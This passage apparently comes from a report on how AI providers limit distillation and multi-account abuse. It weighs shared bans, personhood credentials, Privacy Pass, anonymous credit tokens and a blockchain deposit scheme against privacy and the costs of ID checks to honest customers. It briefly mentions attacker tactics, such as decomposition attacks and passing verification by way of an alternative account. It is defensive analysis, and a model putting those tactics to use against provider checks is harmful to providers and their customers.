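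Sharing also spreads mistakes. If five providers each wrongly ban 0.1% of honest customers, independently, and all of them copy one another's bans, about 0.5% lose access everywhere. It is therefore safer to use a shared indicator to select accounts for review than to close them. Hashing phone numbers before sharing them gives little privacy, because a computer can hash every possible number and look for matches.

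### Proving to be one person without giving a name

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which let someone prove that they are a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. The design is open, but a simple version works like this:

1. The user's device creates a secret number *k*. The issuer checks that the person has not enrolled before and signs *k* without seeing it.
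2. To open an account, the device calculates a pseudonym, Hash(*k*, name of the service).
3. The device sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the issuer signed the *k* behind it without revealing *k* or the signature.

A person always has the same pseudonym at a given provider, so the provider can limit them to one account and keep them out after a ban. They have a different pseudonym at another provider, and the issuer can't trace either one. This protects privacy, but it also means two providers can't use the credential to discover that they have the same attacker.

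Adler and colleagues want several issuers so that no single issuer controls access. With five issuers and one account per credential, a person could have five accounts that the provider can't link. An attacker would need 13 people to get 65 accounts and 4,800 people to get 24,000, but only two people for a decomposition attack that uses eight accounts.

Other credentials limit queries instead of accounts. In Privacy Pass, as Cloudflare describes it, an issuer signs a fixed number of tokens for each user without seeing the tokens. The user submits one with each request, and the service accepts each token only once. Nobody can link the tokens to the user or to each other. This system could cap the number of queries in a distillation campaign, but it would make decomposition harder to detect because the provider couldn't tell which requests came from the same person. A service also can't cancel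 the unused tokens of someone it has caught.

Two newer schemes address some of the practical problems. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials let a user make many requests at once with a single credential. Anonymous Credit Tokens replace the credential after every request, so a service could stop an abuser by withholding the next one. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is discussing both, and Cloudflare says the work is at an early stage.

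Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose anonymous deposits. A user puts money into a program on a blockchain and spends numbered tickets, each of which can pay for one query. For ticket *i* and message *M*, the user's device calculates

y = k + a·x, where a = Hash(k, i) and x = Hash(M)

and sends *x* and *y*. One such point says nothing useful about *k*, since many lines pass through it. If the user spends the same ticket on two messages, the provider has two points on one line and can solve for *k*. With small numbers, the points (2, 13) and (5, 22) give a = 9/3 = 3 and k = 13 − 3·2 = 7. Anyone who knows *k* can then claim the deposit.

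A second deposit covers forbidden requests. If the provider finds such a request, it can have the deposit destroyed but can't keep the money, so it gains nothing from false accusations. The blockchain records each destroyed deposit, so outsiders can check how often the provider does this. Unlike a personhood credential, the scheme doesn't limit anyone to one deposit, so a rich attacker can still make many.

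In reply to the proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer argued that response times and answer lengths could be used to link a user's requests again. Another respondent thought the prompts would eventually identify the user, and saw no market for the service. A third noted that the deposit is public, so even before the first query, observers may learn who is paying for private AI use.

OpenAI and Anthropic still ask for a physical document when they check identity, and they do not accept even mobile driving licences. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on these licences.

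### What identity checks cost honest customers

Some people have no passport or driving licence, or have one from a country the provider doesn't support. Others have valid documents and still fail verification. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer described completing the ID and selfie checks, then being rejected with no second try and no access to GPT-5. In *Organization could not be verified*, another user passed by inviting an alternative account to the organisation and verifying that one. The same method would presumably work for someone with a borrowed identity.

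OpenAI doesn't let support staff override verification results, and in August 2026 it said that Daybreak verification allowed no retries or appeals. It also removed Blue access from some individual users after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited those it had emailed to reapply, but didn't guarantee approval. Rules that limit each person to one account make such errors more serious, because a wrongly banned customer, like an attacker, can't open a new account.

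Journalists and researchers may have good reasons not to attach their names to their queries. A reporter's questions could reveal an unpublished story or a source, and someone testing a provider's safeguards may want to be treated like an ordinary customer. Anthropic says it uses identity data only to confirm who users are and to meet legal and safety obligations, and that Persona holds the images. But Anthropic can view the records through Persona's platform, and it may have to disclose them in response to valid legal process. TechRadar reported that some users were already worried about how the companies would store and use their data.

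A breach could also do lasting harm, since people can change a leaked password but not their face. The provider could reduce this risk by deleting the images soon after the check, but it would then have less evidence if someone appealed.

Some customers will leave rather than show ID. If a million people sign up and 2% quit at the ID check, the provider loses 20,000 honest customers, almost as many as the number of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report. Requiring ID only for the most dangerous capabilities affects far fewer people, but it leaves distillation of ordinary answers almost as cheap as before.
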